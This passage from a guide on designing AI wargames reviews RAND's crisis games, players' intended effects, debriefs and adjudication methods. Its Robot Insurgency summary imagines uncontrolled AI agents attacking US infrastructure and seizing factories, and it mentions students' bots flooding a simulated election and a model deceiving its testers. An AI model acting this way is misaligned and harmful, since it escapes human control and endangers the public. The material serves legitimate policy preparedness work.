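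The table also shows who has to attend. The designer needs somebody who can play the company well, but doesn't need anybody to play the Chinese government unless the ministers turn to a Chinese supplier. The scenario needs only a date and a believable reason for the cut-off.

"Should we build our own model?" is a poor question for a game because players would answer with opinions about costs and national pride, which a survey could collect. "How badly would we suffer without our own model?" assumes that going without one would be harmful. A neutral question would be "What do ministers do when they lose access?" The sponsor could then decide whether that is tolerable.

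The sponsor also has to choose how narrow the question should be. According to Bartels, broad questions tend to produce topics for later study, while focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. A government that has never thought about losing access may well prefer a broad question.

### How RAND built its "Day After" games

RAND's games about AGI started with the almost equally vague goal of understanding how the United States should prepare for AGI. They use a much older format. In the 1990s, RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* described a "Day After" exercise in which senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imagined attack on information systems. Analysts had previously used the method to study nuclear proliferation.

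Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the AI version in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. (Infinite Potential is the platform on which RAND runs the games.) They expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. From this they derive three key questions. What did the players try to understand, and what information did they seek? What capabilities did they wish they had? Which playbooks (prepared response plans) did they think somebody should write?

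These are good key questions because a note-taker can answer all three by listening. They also depend on RAND's expectation about crises. Someone who thought Congress could pass a sensible law before a crisis would ask what the law should contain, and would need a different game.

A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare. In most of the published scenarios about American security, they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their office but need not imitate the person who currently holds it. RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that the rest of the world looks much as it does today.

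The game has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss possible actions and advise the president. The news is usually worse in the second briefing. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first response, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

A dedicated note-taker records the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players mention or that their discussion implies. Analysts then compare the notes from several sessions. This makes the results easy to combine, but note-takers have a lot of freedom in deciding what a discussion implies. If players complain that they cannot tell who attacked them, one note-taker might record a need for better intelligence and another a need for better cooperation with AI companies.

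Because the sessions are short, RAND has run many of them. Around the time of the first report, in October 2025, Girven, who works on the series, wrote in a post that there had been 52 sessions of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per session.

The later totals overlap, so adding them up would count some games twice. One 2026 RAND report covers 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios on subjects from a cyber crisis to energy on the Korean Peninsula. Another draws on 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026 that took place in Europe or had European scenarios. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) adds seven games from June 2025 to April 2026. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers another set of 26,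 from April 2025 to May 2026, but one of its two scenarios is also among the five in the first report.

### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. The players decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

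All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, which is not very surprising because RAND had withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players to consider it. The more useful finding is how much the players' preferred response depended on who was responsible. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. It would be hard for a government to mobilise against China and seek its help at the same time.

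Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. They also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but did not know which ones, or whether the government could. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from abroad. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, with suggestions ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

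Some of the most interesting points came up only once or twice. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, so the government might not be able to coordinate anything. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

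### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. It opens with news that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

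The players had to judge whether either claim was believable, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. The scenario again made this response likely, because it consists of two claims that nobody in the room can verify. The players also looked for ways to help American companies, including investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data.

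The players' disagreements were more informative. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. How urgent the situation seemed depended on what each player meant by "AGI". A real committee could waste its first hour in the same way if its members used one word for different things. A one-page definition written in advance could prevent this.

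### What RAND's findings cannot show

RAND's claims for the method are fairly modest. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say that their list of capabilities contains only what players happened to raise. They put off judging which policies would be best until they have run individual scenarios many more times. They also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between sessions, so the four games were not exact repetitions.

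The findings are also limited by who played. Of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts. One session consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 players in another were junior analysts. If the key question is what senior officials would want to know, the session with only officials should count for more, but the report mostly presents the four sessions together.

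Some of RAND's later conclusions go further than the games can support. The economic report states that the American tax system "isn't built for an AI economy". That may be true, but the games show only that players expected a tax shortfall. An economist could estimate its size from wages, profits and the tax code. In the Societal Warfare games, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' distrust of AI. RAND reports that players found that such campaigns succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. But all the players acted as members of the Principals Committee and nobody played the public, so this is what the players believed, not something they observed.

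The method of analysis has changed as the number of games has grown. For the economic report, RAND used an internal AI tool to summarize the notes, then had the summary checked for accuracy and completeness. This saves a great deal of reading, but it may also make it easier to miss a remark made in only one session, such as the warning about compromised communications.

A more basic limit is that all the players in these crisis games are on the same side. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of another RAND report, describes six sessions in 2025 about a Chinese AI system that is rapidly closing the security gaps American spies had used to enter Chinese networks. Many players wanted to sabotage the system before they lost their remaining access, and some suggested trying to steal it. This is evidence of how experienced people might argue in a real crisis meeting. But there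 was no Chinese team to retaliate, so the players did not face the consequences of their recommendations.

### Tsunami and relations between states

RAND has also designed a game about how the development and use of AGI would affect relations between states, a question that one government's advisers cannot answer by themselves. The game, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), focuses on the decisions of national leaders who are bringing AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural difficulties.

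The difference is clearest in the notes a designer would have to take. In a Day After game, the useful note is "the players asked who owns the infected data centres", which concerns something a government lacks on a particular day. For a question about relations between states, it would be something like "two allies stopped sharing technology after one of them automated its army". That kind of pattern develops over several turns and only appears if different players pursue different national interests.

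A question like Tsunami's comes closer to what most people want to know about AGI, but the answer also depends on more assumptions. Someone has to decide what AGI does to an economy or an army before the players can react to it. In a game about a two-hour crisis meeting, the designer can avoid most of these assumptions by keeping the rest of the world as it is today. RAND presents Tsunami's results as lessons about designing such games and about how nations might behave, which is a weaker claim than predicting how they will behave.

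### Finding questions and answering them

Many wargamers would say that all these games are better at finding questions than at answering them. Like NATO's wargamers, Bartels recommends using games early in a decision, and she advises sponsors to learn from games rather than try to prove things with them. An engineer can compare a model of a tank with a real tank, but a game about human decisions has too many variables to be checked that way. Researchers at the Hoover Institution value games mainly for showing how and why people's choices led to a particular outcome.

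RAND's results fit this view well. The Robot Insurgency report lists seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks, and nearly every item requires work by somebody else. For example, players wanted to know which machines the government can shut down, a question that engineers and lawyers will have to answer. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Bartels shows how this division of labour can work with the example of an office that runs a game to find promising technologies and then builds models of the best ones.

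A game can directly answer questions about how people decide. A designer who runs the same game with many groups and changes only one thing is running an experiment. It could disprove, for example, the hypothesis that officials contact China sooner once they know the attacker is an AI. RAND has suggested future sessions in which players can identify the attacker quickly, or in which the government has invested in protecting its infrastructure. If players who can identify the attacker quickly argue just as long and choose the same actions as the first four groups, then faster attribution is worth less than those groups believed.

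The reply is right in principle, but the number of groups matters a lot. Players in one room influence each other, so a session with 12 people produces one result, not 12. Suppose RAND ran four sessions, let two of the groups identify the attacker, and found that only those two contacted Beijing. If identification made no difference and two of the four groups were going to contact Beijing anyway, chance would produce this result one time in six. With eight sessions, four of each kind, a split this clean would happen by chance one time in 70.

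An organisation that has run dozens of sessions could plausibly run eight for this purpose. It would have to repeat one scenario without improving it and find around a hundred players with similar experience. The sessions would also show only how people behave in the game, not whether officials would do the same in a real crisis. The sceptics are right about a sponsor who can afford only a single afternoon. In that case, the designer should choose a key question with the aim of finding a better question, not an answer.

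## What participants should think, feel and do

A key question is what the sponsor will learn from the players. Many sponsors also want the game to change the players, and for some games about AI this is the only aim. Designers can sort these intended effects simply by asking what participants should think, feel and do.

"Think" covers what participants understand or question after the game. An official might discover that no law lets the government close a data centre, or might stop assuming that an ally would share what it knows. "Feel" covers what participants experience during play, such as the pressure of answering before they have all the facts. "Do" covers what they do back at work, such as writing a plan they found was missing.

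A game can succeed in changing what participants think, feel or do and fail at the other two. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) mentions a game that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004, which did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina. The players may have understood the danger but gone back to offices where nobody had to act on it.

### Where the scheme comes from

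The scheme comes mainly from advertising and public relations. *How advertising works*, a research review, credits the first formal model to E. St. Elmo Lewis in 1898. In his model, a customer moves from attention to interest, desire and finally action. In *A Model for Predictive Measurements of Advertising Effectiveness* (1961), Lavidge and Steiner asked what advertising should achieve before considering how to measure it. The textbook *Mass Media Research* cites a 1982 division of persuasion into knowing, feeling and doing.

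Communication planners now use a shorter version. *A Time-Tested Framework for Communication*, from the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA), recommends asking at the start of any campaign what the audience should know, feel and do. In *Think, Feel and Do*, the consultancy PeopleShift describes learning the scheme from internal communications teams and using it to plan workshops. The podcast Bite Size Comms says the scheme has no definitive creator.

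Educators divide learning in a similar way. Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning, has a cognitive domain for knowledge and an affective one for feelings and attitudes. In a talk for professional wargamers, Aggie Hirst quotes Roman and Brown, who value wargames for training in the cognitive and "increasingly, affective" domains. In *Educational Wargaming*, Combe (2021) matches each step of Alice and David Kolb's learning cycle (thinking, doing, feeling and watching) to a phase of a game. Players think while they learn the rules and plan, do and feel while they play, and watch when they look back on what happened. The communication planners' version has no equivalent of watching, which is a gap for a wargame because players have little time to reflect while they play.

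It is unclear who first asked what wargame participants should think, feel and do. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook on influence addresses a similar question about attitudes, perceptions and behaviour, but for the audiences a game represents, such as the population of a foreign country, rather than for its participants.

A designer who borrows the scheme has to change it in two ways. First, a game designer can plan only what people feel during play, while an advertiser wants a lasting feeling about a product. Second, the designer shouldn't assume the order that the advertising models suggest, in which people first learn something, then care about it, then act. Some evidence against this order comes from World Climate, a role-play in which six delegations negotiate emissions cuts and a computer model calculates the resulting warming. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining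 role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed 2,042 participants in 39 sessions. On average, participants gained knowledge, a sense of urgency and a stronger intention to act. Those whose urgency grew most also tended to show the largest gains in intention, but gains in knowledge were not linked to gains in intention.

These were intentions that people stated shortly after an absorbing afternoon, and some people may give higher ratings to everything. Still, a designer should not assume that players who understand a problem will act on it.

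EUMETSAT's *Planning for change with a Think-do-feel table* usefully adds people's starting point. Trainers at the European weather satellite agency fill in one column for what people think, do and feel now and another for afterwards, then consider why people are where they are. The first column is easy to skip, but without it a sponsor may set out to make officials "realise that AI matters" when they realised it two years ago and are waiting for a budget.

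### Effects and conclusions

An intended effect should leave participants free to disagree about policy. For example, a designer might want participants to notice how little time there is to consult allies. A supporter of an AI treaty who notices this may want governments to agree on rules in advance, while an opponent may decide that a treaty is useless if nobody can consult anyone before acting. A designer who instead aims to make participants support the treaty has agreed to produce a particular answer, because opponents can comply only by changing sides.

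The lessons players take from a game also have to be true. If governments would really have two days to consult and the game gives them ten minutes, players will learn something false about how much time governments have, whatever they decide about the treaty. The designer needs evidence from other sources for any lesson the game is meant to teach.

One project can have both kinds of aim. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that Intelligence Rising has exposed its players to the complexity and uncertainty of AI governance. This is an effect rather than a conclusion, because people of any opinion can come to find a subject more complicated. They also report that their games brought out how destabilising AI races are and how crucial international cooperation is. Those findings are open to argument, and a game designed to teach them would be aiming for participants to reach particular conclusions.

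Sponsors of AI games are probably most inclined to ask that participants "take AI risk seriously", which can mean at least three things. It can mean spending time on the arguments, which a sceptic can do and remain a sceptic. It can mean believing that the risk is high, which experts disagree about. Or it can mean spending more money on the problem, which is a policy. The designer has to ask which one the sponsor means. If it is the first, a better wording would be "describe one way an AI incident could reach your department, and say what evidence would make you think it more or less likely". Participants who finish the game less worried can still meet that aim.

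"Understand that racing makes accidents more likely" is not a fair intended effect if the rules make every hurried project more dangerous, because players who reach that conclusion are only repeating the designer's rules. It becomes fair if the designer rewords it as a question, such as "What did your team give up to go faster?", and if a team can go fast without an accident.

It seems acceptable to tell participants to appoint somebody to decide on shutdowns. Hardly anyone disputes that an organisation should know who decides, and the instruction leaves the decision itself to the person appointed.

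World Climate is harder to classify. The facilitator challenges the delegations to keep warming well below 2 °C, and Rooney-Varga and colleagues count a stronger intention to fight climate change as a success. By the test above, that intention is a conclusion. In the game's defence, the briefing papers do not prescribe any policy, the model rests on peer-reviewed science, and users can change its assumptions. Gains were just as strong among Americans who oppose government regulation of markets. A game about AI could copy the format but could not be defended in the same way, because there is no accepted model for calculating how a given treaty would change the risk from AI.

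*Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of course slides, warns that if every team reaches the same conclusion, the game was probably not challenging enough. Sometimes every team agrees because the answer is obvious. To check whether the rules force the conclusion instead, the designer can ask a colleague who disagrees with the sponsor to play a trial game and see whether the rules allow the opposite conclusion.

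### How design produces experience

If players are to feel worried, the feeling has to come from the situation in the game, because players who are told to feel worried will mostly just respond politely. Perla and McGrady think games affect people more strongly than films or novels because players create part of the story themselves. The designers supply a date, a crisis and some roles, and the players add everything they say and decide. Players must also act on what they are told and answer to the other players for the results.

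**Deadlines** put players under pressure and leave them feeling that they have missed something. Changeist's *When The Future Pushes Back* describes simulations that fit years of technological change into three hours, with teams such as businesses, policymakers and activists voting on how fast a technology should advance. Compressing time exaggerates how long conversations take. If 20 minutes of play stand for six hours, a five-minute conversation with an ally takes up an hour and a half of the story. Players will certainly notice how little time there is to consult allies, but the game's compressed clock will have caused the shortage. The designer can reduce the problem by letting a short crisis run in real time, or by counting each consultation as the time it would really take.

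A tight deadline can also leave players too busy to learn. Combe and other students at the US Marine Corps University designed Able Archer 83, a two-player card game about the Cold War. They tried giving players 20 minutes to choose their cards, and then as long as they liked. Some players used the extra time to plan carefully, while others said they could not start learning until they started playing.

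**Secrecy** makes players suspicious, and sometimes makes them lie. Real Life's *Command and Control* describes players of the board game Diplomacy, who make and break secret alliances, as surprised afterwards at how ruthless people had been. In an AI game, private orders let a company promise to pause training while continuing it. The designer has to choose carefully what to hide. Combe's team used screens to hide each side's board from the other, and later concluded that players might learn more if they could see the opponent's score but not the opponent's goals. Players who can see what a rival has done but not why are in roughly the position of a government watching a foreign AI programme.

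**Scarce actions** produce regret, because choosing one thing means giving up another. A government that can take only two actions in a turn cannot brief its allies, inspect a laboratory and reassure the public all in that turn. But the limit has to affect players' choices. The game Able Archer 83 included the American scale of nuclear alert, and a player who pushed it to the highest level lost. The designers wanted this to make the world feel unstable, but in practice the scale hardly mattered and players could ignore it. Designers can find this kind of failure only by running trial games.

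**Loyalty to a role** makes players defend interests they don't share. A safety researcher who plays the head of an AI company, with investors to satisfy and a rival close behind, may be surprised by how reasonable it seems to skip a test. Perla and McGrady argue that being responsible for a role's decisions creates empathy for the people who hold that role in reality. Designers can strengthen this loyalty by giving each player a private goal and somebody to answer to, such as a board that can dismiss them. But because players know "it's only a game", they can also behave in ways they would avoid in their jobs, and a player who launches missiles out of boredom doesn't learn how a president would make that decision.

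**Losses caused by others** make players feel angry and dependent. *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*, an article in War on the Rocks, says, "When people lose in games, they feel the loss." If a company team loses its lead because a government team leaked its plans, its players can confront the leakers and find out why they did it. If the facilitator instead draws a card that says "your plans have leaked", the players are more likely to resent the facilitator. Changeist's simulations fall between these two cases because the players' votes trigger events that suddenly double one team's influence or halve another's.

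Changeist also reports that similar coalitions often form whether the story is about AI or a supernatural catastrophe, and takes this as a sign of something fundamental in how groups deal with sudden change. But all the stories use the same basic rules, which may be a simpler explanation for the coalitions. Changeist publishes no measurements that would distinguish between these explanations.

Rules can also have unintended effects. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 teams of Australian students built AI bots to sway a fictional election with 4,000 simulated voters. The organisers hoped it would make students better at dealing with misinformation. Teams scored points for likes and reposts as well as for changing voters' minds, so most posted as much as they could. They produced about seven million posts, roughly 60%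 of everything on the platform.

The organisers surveyed 256 students before the competition and 83 afterwards. The students had not become more confident at spotting bots, which may be a good thing if modern bots are hard to spot. Before the competition, they tended to agree that they would feel guilty about deliberately spreading misinformation. Their general attitudes to creating content, by hand or automatically, were much the same afterwards. Still, a game that rewards manipulation for four weeks could make manipulation feel more ordinary, so a designer should write down the unwanted effects as well as the wanted ones, and measure both.

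### Strong feeling, memory and judgement

Many wargamers believe that emotion makes a game memorable. *Forging Wargamers*, a collection from the Marine Corps University, includes the claim that players remember pivotal decisions for the rest of their lives. Combe lists intensity among the "laws of learning", meaning that students learn more from experiences that arouse strong feelings. The claim about lifelong memories is based on practitioners' experience rather than tests of players years later, but most people who have played a tense game will find it believable.

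Perla and McGrady observe that players in an intense game lose sight of how unlikely an event is and concentrate on what it would be like. They see this as an advantage, because leaders too easily dismiss disasters that seem improbable. It is also a danger, because vivid events tend to seem more likely than dull ones. A minister who has spent an afternoon failing to stop a rogue AI may understand much better what the government lacks, but judge the likelihood of the situation much less accurately than before.

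Perla and McGrady use the example of Dark Winter, a June 2001 game about a smallpox attack. Former governors and senior officials took part, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider too high and which made the epidemic almost impossible to stop. Nunn later told Congress that the players had gone through three weeks of "simulated shock, stress, and horror", and he concluded that the country was unprepared. He may well have been right, but the players' desperation was partly a response to the designers' assumption, so it was not evidence that the assumption was correct. Later exercises about other diseases used some of Dark Winter's assumptions.

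Perla and McGrady suggest that the game could have been just as stressful with a smaller outbreak among pregnant women, or with one or two cases and no idea what would follow. In an AI game, a designer can probably make players feel responsible by having them decide whether to trust a single hospital's AI system or switch it off. This scenario needs far fewer doubtful assumptions than one in which a million people die in the second turn.

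The debrief has to keep what players learned from the feeling while correcting what it distorted. It works best in a fixed order.

1. Before anyone speaks, each player writes down the strongest moment and what they felt. This gives the note-taker a record that the discussion has not yet changed.
2. The players leave their roles. The person who broke an agreement explains what the role gained by it, so that nobody goes home angry with a colleague.
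3. The group traces each strong moment to its cause, which may be a player's choice, a rule or an assumption about the world. The facilitator shows the list of assumptions and says which ones experts dispute.
4. The players say what would have to be true for the event to happen in reality, and how likely they think that is. The facilitator then gives them an outside estimate, if a respectable one exists.
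5. Only now do they discuss what to do at work, because a plan made in the first five minutes will mostly be a reaction to the ending.

The debrief takes at least 45 minutes. Combe admits that his team neglected it at first, then found that players learned a good deal from the guided discussion, partly because they had played so differently. When a game runs late, the facilitator should drop a turn rather than the debrief. Hirst criticises military wargamers for concentrating on whether games work and neglecting how they affect players. If a player is still upset the next day, phoning them is more important than sending a questionnaire.

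### A game for the animal movement

Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 for a wargame about AGI and animals. Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, organised it to find out whether the movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly and tension between great powers grew. It adapted the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. The organisers ran the exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, tried a new scenario about animals at another conference, and then revised it for Warsaw.

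The game lasted three hours and had four rounds. Players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media, according to their expertise. The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI system for raising caged chickens domestically and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

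Things went badly for the advocates. In the first round, the American team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Large campaigns against the Chinese chicken system had little effect in Africa, where the meat was cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and this worked until AGI made them replaceable and the American government ordered the company to fire them. Some advocacy groups lost their charitable status. But employees of AI companies became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, and governments outside the United States invested in alternative proteins to secure their food supply. By the last round, the United States and China were close to war.

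One participant said the game had made them sad, and another said they now saw a "rapidly closing window of opportunity". The organisers concluded that familiar tactics such as public pressure had no time to work. They advised the movement to build relationships with AI companies, plan for sudden donations and connect its message to food security.

The game seems to have made experienced campaigners question their habits, at least on the day. It is weaker as a test of the movement's strategies, partly because, as one player pointed out, the animal groups had arrived without a prepared strategy. The design also favoured the main finding. Public campaigns need years, but the players had four rounds, with AGI's arrival announced halfway through. Both versions of the animal game ended in confrontation between the United States and China, but both were adapted from an exercise about an AI race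 between those countries.

The organisers acknowledge much of this. They say that the game is not a prediction, and that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals. They could also replay it with slower AI progress. If public campaigns still failed, the advice to move away from them would be much more convincing. The third kind of effect is unknown, because the organisers collected comments but did not report whether any of the 19 leaders changed what their organisation does.

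### Observers and readers

Most people who hear about a game did not play it, so a sponsor should decide separately what observers and readers should take away from it.

Observers hear the arguments but don't have to make decisions. A team that misses a deadline may look incompetent to them, while the players know they were waiting for a reply from another table. Important observers can also make players cautious. If the sponsor insists on inviting observers, the designer can give each one a job, such as following one team and noting what it didn't know when it made a decision. This helps observers see the game more as the players do and keeps them from giving advice.

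Readers can react strongly too. Perla and McGrady recount how Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about a biological attack, alarmed President Clinton more than his official briefings had. He asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. In March 1998 the White House ran a wargame on the same subject, and after a special cabinet meeting in April Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Nobody can say how much the novel contributed to that request and how much the game did. But designers should want readers to check a scenario with experts, as Clinton did.

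A game report is usually a story with one ending, which readers easily mistake for a forecast. One commenter on the account of the Warsaw game thanked the organisers for their in-depth forecasting, although the account says plainly that it is not a prediction. A disclaimer near the end is evidently not enough, so the report should begin with the assumptions and mark the moments when the players nearly chose something else. A sensible goal is for readers to be able to name two assumptions on which the result depends.

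### From a vague request to a one-page brief

Suppose a foreign ministry asks a designer for a game that will make its directors take AI seriously. The designer asks Downes-Martin's questions and learns that an ally recently wanted the ministry's support for its response to a cyberattack. The ally gave the ministry two hours to answer and heard back after two days. The foreign and interior ministries had each assumed that the decision was theirs. The directors already take AI seriously and expect the next request to involve AI agents, but they don't know who is allowed to answer it.

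The designer sends back this brief for the sponsor to sign.

> The foreign ministry wants to be able to answer an ally's urgent request about an AI incident before the deadline passes. The director-general, who sponsors the game, leaves the post in nine months, so the ministry needs the report within four. The game should help the ministry learn whom officials consult before they answer, whom they leave out when time runs short, and what they need to know about the incident before they commit the country. After the game, participants should know which steps of their own approval process take too long for a two-hour deadline. During play, they should feel the strain of owing an ally an answer they are not ready to give. Within three months, the two ministries should agree in writing who answers such a request. The game does not favour any particular answer to the ally. Twelve people play in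 four teams of three. Serving officials play the two ministries, former diplomats play the ally, and people who have worked for cloud providers play a company with two data centres in the country. The ally believes that AI agents are attacking its power grid from these data centres and asks the government to close them. Before play, the facilitator secretly rolls a die to decide whether criminals, a foreign state or nobody controls the agents. The company would lose its largest customer if the data centres closed, and it knows more about the agents than it has said. The teams sit in separate rooms and play four 30-minute turns in real time. The facilitator plays the lawyers and ministers' offices, taking as long to reply as they do in the ministries' records. Closing a data centre requires both ministries' signatures. If no answer arrives, the ally decides for itself what to do. The next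 morning, the teams deal with the consequences in a fifth turn of 20 minutes.

Because the clock runs in real time and the delays come from records, players who run out of time learn something about their ministries. The strain comes from an ally played by people, who can complain, bargain or lose patience. Requiring two signatures makes players confront the dispute over who decides. The die stops the designer from always making a rogue AI responsible, which would push every group towards the same lesson about AI.

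The game takes about three and a half hours, including a briefing and a proper debrief. The designer also needs to state in the brief how they will check each effect.

| Effect | Before play | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think: know which steps do not fit into two hours | Players list the steps for a sample request and estimate how long each takes | They do the same for a new request, after the debrief | They do the same for a third request |
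| Feel: the strain of owing an answer | Players rate how tense such a request would make them, and estimate the chance of one within a year | They rate how tense they were and name the worst moment, before the debrief | They describe the moment they remember best, and estimate the chance again |
| Do: agree who answers | The designer asks both ministries for any written rule | The directors name who will draft the agreement, and by what date | The designer asks to see the agreement, and the sponsor sends a surprise test request |

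The questions in the first row have right answers. If a player guesses before the game that the legal check takes ten minutes, the records show 45 minutes, and the player answers 40 three months later, the player has learned something. The estimates in the second row help check whether emotion has distorted players' judgment. If players come to think a real request is far more likely, and nothing in the news explains the change, the game has probably frightened them into a belief without giving them evidence for it. The designer should then tell the sponsor.

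Combe points out that comparing test results from before and after play may require a second group who did not play. Here, a dozen colleagues waiting for a later session could do the written tasks at the same times. If they improve as much as the players, something other than the game, such as a memo, probably caused the improvement. With twelve people in each group, only a large difference between the groups would be good evidence that the game had an effect.

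How participants handle a surprise request matters more than whether they sign an agreement. Two ministries can easily agree in writing that a committee of nine will answer every request, but an ally that sends one will still be waiting for an answer two days later.

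## Unscripted play: what is fixed and what players decide

A wargame is unscripted if its course and ending depend on the players' decisions and are not settled beforehand. The organisers can still fix things such as the opening situation, the roles and each role's powers. They can also prepare injects, which are new events or information that they introduce during play.

A badly planned inject can take a decision away from the players. Suppose the organisers plan to announce in the third turn that a foreign government has stolen an American company's AI model. If the company spends the first two turns improving its security and the theft succeeds anyway, its decision has no effect. The organisers can avoid this by planning only an attempted theft and letting the company's security determine the odds of success. They can still script an earthquake near a chip factory, because no player could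 have prevented it.

A game can have strict rules and still be unscripted. Chess has stricter rules than any wargame about AI, yet nobody knows in advance how a game will end.

### A test and a scale

A designer can test whether a game is unscripted by picking an important decision and asking the adjudicator what would have followed from the opposite choice, with everything else the same, including the dice rolls. If the next scene would have been the same, the decision did not matter. The dice rolls have to stay the same because luck alone can make a game end differently each time, even if the players' decisions have no effect.

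Designers can test whether players' choices matter by running two trial games beforehand, asking the test players to make opposite choices at one point, and comparing what happens. This is more reliable than asking an adjudicator who has just run a game, who will be inclined to say that the choices mattered.

Some unscripted games still tend towards one ending. If the game ends in war for most groups, the designer should ask whether any series of decisions would have kept the peace, and whether the adjudicator would have accepted those decisions.

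Games range from stories with a fixed ending to role-play in which almost everything is open.

| Kind of game | What the organisers fix | What the players decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed story | Every event and the ending | Nothing, though they may discuss what they would have done |
| Branching story | Every branch and every ending | Which branch to follow |
| Prepared crisis | The opening and the later briefings | What to recommend |
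| Open game with a fixed trend | The opening, the roles and one development, such as the pace of AI progress | Everything else within their roles' powers |
| Open game with detailed rules | The opening, the roles, and what actions cost | The course and the ending |
| Free role-play | Sometimes only a starting date | Actions, and often the roles and the subject |

In RAND's crisis games, such as the one Predd and colleagues describe, the second briefing is prepared before the players recommend anything.

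Giving players more freedom can make games harder to compare. If every group receives the same second briefing, analysts can compare how the groups responded. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns in their early free-form games because the scenarios differed so much. In one, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, a basic income kept most people content, and China was about to send 10,000 settlers to Mars. AGI had also been built, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

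Free play also needs players who are willing to do unlikely things. If everyone always chooses the most probable action, the game will have fewer surprises than real life. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest that for about one action in ten, players choose something they think has only a 10% chance of being taken. With four teams each taking two actions per turn for five turns, that would be about four surprises.

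### Four ways to decide what happens

Players choose their actions, but someone or something else has to determine the consequences. Every method of adjudication lets someone steer the game, often unintentionally.

With **fixed rules**, the designer steers the game before play begins. If the rules make more computing power always produce better AI, a company team with a clever plan for using less of it gains nothing. Fixed rules do treat every team alike, and anyone can read them and object. But players may concentrate on mastering the rules and learn little about the subject. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal *War Room*, reports that instructors at the college had this problem with their earlier rule-based games.

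**Expert judgement** is much faster. Some Prussian officers found the original *Kriegsspiel* too laborious, and their successors developed "free" *Kriegsspiel*, in which the director relied on experience instead of charts and tables. War Room quotes a complaint from the time that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!" Even an experienced director can mislead the players. A facilitator who thinks AI companies cannot keep secrets will let most leaks succeed, and the players may conclude that the game showed how easily secrets leak from these companies.

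In a matrix game, the players decide the result by argument. This favors persuasive players and beliefs that everyone in the room shares. AI safety researchers might not question a claim that a model has deceived its testers, while economists might argue about it for ten minutes. The facilitator can ask one player each turn to argue against every action, including those that seem obvious.

Dice stop a facilitator from choosing the result, but the facilitator still chooses the odds. Suppose a government tries to steal an AI model, and the facilitator thinks it has about a 70% chance of success. With one roll, the theft succeeds 70% of the time. If the facilitator instead asks for separate rolls to break in, copy the model and get it out, each with a 70% chance, the theft succeeds only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Few players will notice the difference. The facilitator also decides which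 actions need a roll, and may let an action that seems reasonable succeed automatically.

As a simple safeguard, the facilitator can announce the odds and the reason for them before rolling, so that players can object before anyone knows who will benefit. This takes perhaps half a minute per action, which is practical if the facilitator rolls only for the actions that matter most.

### Language models as adjudicators

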